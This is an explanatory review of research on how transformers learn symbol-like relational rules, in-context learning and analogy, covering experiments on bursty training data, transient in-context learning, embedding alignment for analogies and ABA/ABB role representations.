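Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks show many of the behaviours that once seemed to require symbols in the human mind, such as combining familiar parts in new ways. Behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence of symbolic processing, in people as well as in models. They think networks probably lie somewhere between implementing a traditional symbolic system and working so differently that symbols don't help explain them at all. They also point out that these networks learn from human language, computer code and mathematics, which are symbolic systems.

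*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* presents a language for writing symbolic programs, to study what would allow a transformer to process symbols reliably. This kind of work can help establish what transformers can do in principle, but finding out what a trained model does still requires examining its internals.

An approximate symbol may be enough to count as reasoning rather than recall, since people's reasoning also depends partly on content, but it has to keep working when the words, layout and relation change. The evidence that it does is good for changes of wording, mixed for changes of layout and limited for changes of relation.

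### From one simple rule to analogy

Sameness is probably the easiest relation for a transformer to detect. Attention already works by matching queries with keys, and a head can use the same operation to find a repeated word. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this built-in comparison may have helped the mechanism develop. Transformers have no similar built-in operation for relations such as "causes" or "depends on".

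Analogies between stories are harder still, because they involve relations between relations. Yang and colleagues did not test such analogies, since each of their problems used a single relation.

Lee and colleagues did examine stories, using problems in which a model had to choose between a story with the same underlying structure as the source and a distractor that shared many of the source's nouns. A simple classifier distinguished the two types with an average accuracy of 82.9%, using activations from layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B. But it could have done so by detecting repeated nouns alone, because the distractors shared more nouns with the source.

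A more informative measure matches each token in one story with the token in the other story that has the most similar activations, then counts the pairs in which each token is the other's best match. When the model answered correctly, the source story had more of these pairs with the analogous story than with the distractor. In one case, the pairs with the analogous story included water with air and house with lungs, which correspond in the analogy but have little else in common. When the model answered wrongly, the source story often had more pairs with the distractor.

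This resembles the one-to-one matching in Gentner's theory of analogy. However, the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not change the matches to see whether the model's choice would change. The matches could help produce the answer, or both could result from another process that recognises a similar theme.

Even a mechanism that causes the answer may work only for a narrow range of inputs. Griffiths and colleagues describe one that predicts who receives something, such as "Mary" when a sentence mentions John and Mary and then says that John gave a drink to someone. It fails after small changes in syntax that people would barely notice. They add that its parts are often reusable, and that researchers have found the same circuits in other tasks and languages. Finding the same attention heads in two tasks is therefore better evidence of a general ability than finding a complete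 circuit in one.

The models in these experiments are also much weaker than the best current models, and they mostly answered in a single word or a few letters. A reasoning model can write down a relation, check it against each example and revise it before answering. The heads that complete an ABA line might contribute to every step of this, but they alone cannot explain how the model chooses which relation to write down.

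## Small models trained on controlled data

The attention heads in Llama-3.1 70B show how the model completes an ABA line, but not what in its training text led it to develop those heads. To study such causes, researchers train small models many times from scratch on data they generate themselves, changing one property of the data at a time. They know exactly what each model was trained on, but the tasks are far simpler than language.

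### Data that favour learning from the prompt

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, gave transformers a task they could solve from memory or from the prompt. Each training sequence showed eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label (a number), and then a ninth image for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could learn the labels by memorising them, which the researchers call in-weights learning. But in many sequences the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could also copy its label from the prompt.

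Two tests separated these strategies. The first used characters that were absent from training and labelled them 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so memorised labels were no help. The second used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the ninth character out of the prompt, so only memory could help.

Chan and colleagues call a sequence "bursty" if the same character appears several times in it. Text is bursty too. For example, a rare surname may appear in few articles but many times in each. As the share of bursty sequences rose, models got better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. So did using 20 people's drawings of each character instead of one fixed image. The varied drawings made the whole task harder, but they hindered memorising more than they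 hindered use of the prompt.

In most of these experiments, a model learned one strategy at the expense of the other. The exception came when some characters were much more common than others, following a rule that also describes word frequencies:

frequency of the character ranked x ∝ 1 / x^α

With α = 1, which is close to the value in many languages, the most common character appears ten times as often as the tenth and 1,000 times as often as the thousandth. Models trained on such data memorised the common characters and could still learn new ones from the prompt. With α = 0, all characters were equally common and the models memorised hardly any. Larger values of α weakened in-context learning.

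The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance on the in-context test, even with the same data and number of weights.

Chan and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that in-context learning merely draws on examples seen in training. The results rule out recall of stored items, because the test characters were new. However, throughout training the models had practised finding a matching image and copying its label, always in the same layout. In Pan and colleagues' terms, a model could have recognised a familiar task and performed it on new items.

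### When the ability fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on much the same task for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared and then gradually disappeared, even though the training loss kept falling.

Making the model deeper did not prevent the decline. Using more characters or a wider network slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it, at least for as long as the researchers trained the model. They suggest that the variety of words in natural language may delay the decline, which could explain why nobody had reported it in large language models.

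They call their result the opposite of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and, after much more training, switches to a solution that also works on new ones. So longer training can move a network towards a general method or away from one.

A later study, by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the replacement strategy was a mixture of memory and context. Suppose training always paired character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25, and a test prompt swaps them:

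| Strategy | Answer when the prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then shows X |
|---|---|
| Copy the label next to X in the prompt | 25 |
| Recall X's label and look for it in the prompt | 24 |

Early in training, the two-layer models mostly answered 25. By the end they answered 24, but only if 24 appeared somewhere in the prompt. The second-layer heads, which copied a label to the output, hardly changed. The answer switched because the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous item and began attending to their own position. A researcher who found the second-layer heads in a finished model could easily conclude that the model was still learning from its prompt.

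In-context learning lasted when the prompt contained the exact image to be labelled instead of another drawing of the same character, including in a 12-layer model. In text, a repeated word is usually the same token, so language may favour in-context learning in this respect. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers a more general explanation of such switches, as a trade-off between how well a solution predicts the data and how complex it is.

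Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found a similar decline in models trained on real text. They trained a classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the activations of BERT, an early language model that fills gaps in sentences. The classifier was trained on ordinary sentences, such as "the dog is happy", and tested on sentences in which random vectors, which carry no stored information, replaced the noun and the adjective. A person can still tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug". Across saved versions of BERT, the classifier's accuracy on the random vectors rose early in training and then fell to chance. Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next token as current models do, showed the same pattern.

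Despite the fall to chance, BERT might still have represented the information about the new items, in a form that a classifier trained on ordinary words could not read. But Anand and colleagues also trained small models to produce answers in an artificial version of the task, and those models lost the ability too. It returned when the researchers reset the vectors for all words every 1,000 steps, which prevented the models from relying on stored facts about any word. When the resets stopped partway through training, the models memorised common words and used the context for rare ones.

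### Learning an analogy between two sets

The character task requires matching and copying, but not mapping one system of relations onto another. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, designed a task that does. They created two sets of items with no items in common and gave both the same pattern of relations. In this small illustration, Ann, Bo and Cy form the first set, Pam, Quin and Ray form the second, and r4 and r7 are relations without any meaning:

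| Kind of fact | Facts in training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Single relation | Ann r4 Bo; Bo r7 Cy; Pam r4 Quin; Quin r7 Ray | |
| Composition | Other two-step facts | Ann r4 r7 ? (Cy) |
| Analogy | Ann f Pam; Bo f Quin | Cy f ? (Ray) |

The symbol f means "corresponds to". The model never sees Cy paired with Ray, so it has to work out the answer from their relations to other items. Bo is related to Cy as Quin is to Ray, and Bo corresponds to Quin.

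The main model was a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It first memorised the training facts, then learned to compose relations it had not seen combined, and only later solved the analogies. Composition and analogy depended on different properties of the data. Removing some single relations hardly affected composition, but analogy failed once enough were missing. Analogy took much longer to appear when the sets were larger, and accuracy fell when the relations in the two sets matched less closely.

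The model never learned the analogy with only 100 relation labels, but with 1,000 it did in some settings and later lost it. Minegishi and colleagues argue that a model needs many different relations to tell the items' roles apart.

The default version was easier than most analogies in one respect. It had 10,000 labels for the 90 ordered pairs in each set, so almost every label belonged to just one pair per set, and Cy and Ray appeared next to labels that hardly any other items shared. A model could match them by these shared neighbours, much as GloVe places words with similar neighbours close together. In real analogies, the corresponding relations rarely have identical, nearly unique labels. The default version also had only ten correspondences, so holding out 10% left one to test in each run, though other versions were larger.

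### Alignment and addition

Each item has an embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer. Minegishi and colleagues measured how far apart corresponding items were with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

energy = sum, over corresponding pairs, of (distance between their embeddings)²

This fell substantially before the model began to solve the held-out analogies. A plot of the embeddings also showed the two sets arranged in matching shapes, so that a similar step led from each item to its counterpart. The model could then find the counterpart by addition:

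e_t ≈ e_s + f

Here e_s is the vector of the item in the first set, e_t is the vector of its counterpart and f is the vector of the symbol for "corresponds to". With invented two-number vectors, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Item | Vector | Counterpart | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 2) | Pam | (1, 7) |
| Bo | (3, 1) | Quin | (3, 6) |
| Cy | (4, 4) | Ray | (4, 9) |

The model can learn f = (0, 5) from the first two rows alone. Adding f to Cy's vector gives (4, 9), which is Ray's vector. This works only if the model has already placed Ray at (4, 9), which it can do only by learning Ray's relations to Pam and Quin.

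In the transformer, the attention head copies information about Cy to the position of f, where the model adds it to f's vector. As the model learned the analogy, attention from f to the first item increased, and the step from e_s to e_t aligned more closely with f.

This is the parallelogram that Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed for word analogies, but the items here have no meaning apart from their relations. Vector addition can therefore carry out an analogy that depends on relational roles, so a model whose answer fits a parallelogram may still be using relations.

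Compositional reasoning improved steadily with model size, but analogical reasoning did not. Models with a width (the length of their internal vectors) of 64 almost never learned analogical reasoning, those with widths of 128 and 256 often did, and a width of 512 made it harder again. Deeper models also did worse at first, but they did well after Minegishi and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The researchers therefore caution that the initial result may reflect their training settings rather than depth itself. They report no similar check for width, so the training settings could also explain the decline at 512.

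### The same signs in pretrained models

To test Gemma-2, Minegishi and colleagues put all the relations into the prompt. Item 1 had relation a to item 2 and relation b to item 3, while item 6 had relation a to item 4 and relation b to item 7. They then stated that 1 corresponds to 6 and asked what 3 corresponds to. The version with 2 billion weights assigned a probability of 74% to the right answer, 7.

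In the later layers, corresponding items moved closer together as the probability of the right answer rose. The researchers found the same trend in Llama models and in Gemma-2 9B when it answered questions from E-KAR, a collection of multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language.

This evidence is weaker than the results from small models. Many things change in a network's later layers as the output takes shape, so two trends that appear together there may not be causally related. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence about mechanisms is correlational.

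The results also depended heavily on notation. In the successful prompt, each item was a number preceded by the letter e and enclosed in angle brackets. When Minegishi and colleagues removed the letter and brackets but kept the relations the same, the probability of the right answer fell from 74% to 9%, and the model gave 6 a higher probability. They suggest that the brackets may help the model recognise the items, but a method for finding correspondences that fails without them is not very general.

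### Training on ABA and ABB from scratch

Li and Webb used small-model experiments to study what leads a transformer to represent roles instead of particular words. Each prompt had one complete line and one incomplete line, with words drawn at random from an artificial vocabulary. To illustrate with ordinary words, a prompt might have "lamp river lamp" followed by "fork window ?". The models had the same design as the smallest version of GPT-2, with about 90 million weights.

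To test for roles, Li and Webb changed the model's activations at the third word, which reveals whether the line is ABA or ABB. They first averaged the activations at that position over 1,000 prompts of each type, made from the same words. Differences between words therefore cancel out, and what remains is the difference between the roles. For an ABA prompt, they then made this change in every layer:

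new activation = old activation − ABA average + ABB average

If the model uses this representation of the role, it should now answer "window" instead of "fork", although every word in the prompt is the same. The main measure was the share of prompts on which this happened:

flip rate = prompts on which the changed model gives the other rule's answer ÷ all prompts tested

Li and Webb varied four aspects of the training data:

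| Aspect | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 or more | near 100% |
| Number of rules | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words tied to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

Li and Webb set each of these themselves, so the results are evidence that diversity causes models to develop the role representation. The comparison between two and ten rules is weaker evidence than the others because the length of the lines also changed. The two rules produce three-word lines, while the ten produce five-word lines such as ABCBA.

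The models trained on 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, a failure that an ordinary test would reveal. The models trained on words tied to one role are more informative because they answered new prompts of the usual kind almost perfectly.

Suppose "lamp" appears only in the A role in the training data and "river" only in the B role. A model can then identify an ABA line from its third word alone, without comparing that word with the first two. This shortcut works on every prompt that keeps the words in their usual roles, including prompts the model has never seen. It fails on "river lamp river window fork ?", where the answer is "window", because the model treats "river" as a sign of ABB and answers "fork".

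As the share of words tied to one role rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy on ordinary new prompts stayed near its maximum, while the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. Testing on more ordinary prompts would not have revealed this difference.

Models did not always use a shortcut that was available in the data. With a vocabulary of 100 words, models trained entirely on words with fixed roles failed when the roles were reversed. With 10,000 words, models succeeded on the reversed prompts at every level of bias. Learning each word's role separately may be harder with so many words than learning to compare them.

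A model with a low flip rate could still represent the rule in a form that adding an average does not change, so a low flip rate does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. Models with fixed roles and a small vocabulary also fail on reversed prompts, which is further evidence of a shortcut. For models with small vocabularies and no fixed roles, the evidence is mostly the flip rate.

Those models could not have relied on fixed roles, but they may have memorized complete lines. Fifty words allow only 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 lines of the form ABA or ABB, and the training data had 2 million prompts, so each line appeared in about 400 of them on average. A model could learn which rule goes with each line and still answer correctly when the last two words form a new combination. Ten thousand words allow about 200 million lines, so the same amount of training could cover at most 1% of them.

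### Late rules and smaller models

With vocabularies of 50 and 100 words, the flip rate did rise, but only long after the models had learned to answer correctly, and the change was not visible in their accuracy. This resembles grokking, except that the earlier solution already worked on new prompts.

Li and Webb also compared two model sizes with the 50-word vocabulary. The 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0% when it first answered reliably, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A two-layer model with about half a million weights took longer to answer reliably, but its flip rate was already 96% at that point.

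The researchers think that the smaller model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution and had to learn the rule from the start. If so, extra capacity can delay learning the rule by making a shortcut easier to store. This is the opposite of what we would expect if relational reasoning emerged with scale, but the evidence comes from only two model sizes and one very small vocabulary. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on turning statements into questions, however, larger models learned the structural rule more often than smaller ones. Small-model studies therefore do not show that size generally favours either rules or shortcuts.

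### Networks without attention

Li and Webb also tested whether the role representation depends on the transformer's design. They first removed design features one at a time. Every altered version still had a flip rate of about 90% or more with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They then trained a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, on the whole prompt as one long vector. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach its highest accuracy.

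*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves that ordinary multilayer perceptrons cannot learn relational rules that work on symbols absent from training. This is compatible with Li and Webb's result, because their test prompts were new combinations of words from the training vocabulary. A perceptron can apparently learn a rule that works for every word in that vocabulary and still be unable to apply it to other words.

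Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that transformers can learn such rules for unknown symbols, given enough varied data. One of their tasks is to label pairs such as AA "same" and pairs such as AB "different". For tasks of this type, with high probability, the error on any pair is at most

C × √(log(1/δ) / n) + C × √(1/ρ)

where n is the number of training examples, C is a constant and δ controls how often the bound may fail. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol appears in an example of a given type. If every symbol is equally likely, a "different" pair contains a particular symbol with probability 2/V, where V is the number of symbols, so ρ = V/2. With 50 symbols, the second term is C × √(1/25) = 0.2C. With 5,000 symbols, it is 0.02C. More examples alone cannot reduce this term.

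The formula is consistent with Li and Webb's finding that diversity matters as well as quantity, but the proof applies to a simplified case. It assumes that the transformer is very wide and has one layer, that training changes only the last layer, and that the answer is a number. The researchers also proved that when the model must output the unknown symbol itself, very wide transformers fail even at copying unless their design is modified.

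### How far the results carry

Li and Webb's transformers reproduced only part of the mechanism that Yang and colleagues found in Llama. The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, which identify the role of the third word, but not the symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads that apply the rule in Llama. Instead, they stored the two words of the incomplete line in separate directions of their activations and rotated them according to the rule so that the right word reached the output. Li and Webb suspect that a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which one applies would produce the missing heads, but they have not tested this.

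Models can therefore reach the same answer through different mechanisms, even when each mechanism represents roles, and a small model is not a reliable guide to the details of a large one. The effect of diversity seems less specific to one task. Li and Webb found it again when models had to remember which attribute belonged to which item, as in "cup red plate blue cup ?". The flip rate on this task fell from 100% when no words were tied to one role to 44% when every word was.

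Li and Webb tested the models on only one layout, a complete line followed by an incomplete one, with each word in a fixed place. Their experiments therefore show that a rule can work with many words, but not that it still works when the layout changes. Language models often fail after such changes, as GPT-4 did when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in a matrix.

Small models trained on a single task may also behave differently from large language models, which learn many tasks together from web text and have more capacity for both rules and stored patterns. The small-model experiments show that ordinary training can produce either kind of solution, but they cannot show which one a particular language model uses for a particular problem.

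Experiments with small models suggest where to expect relational reasoning and where to expect recall. Sameness occurs in text with many different words, so training should favor learning it as a rule that applies to any word. Training should favor a general rule for "next" much less, because the order of the alphabet hardly varies. Researchers could check this by training some small models on lists that always keep one order and others on lists whose order varies, then testing both groups on an order that neither has seen.
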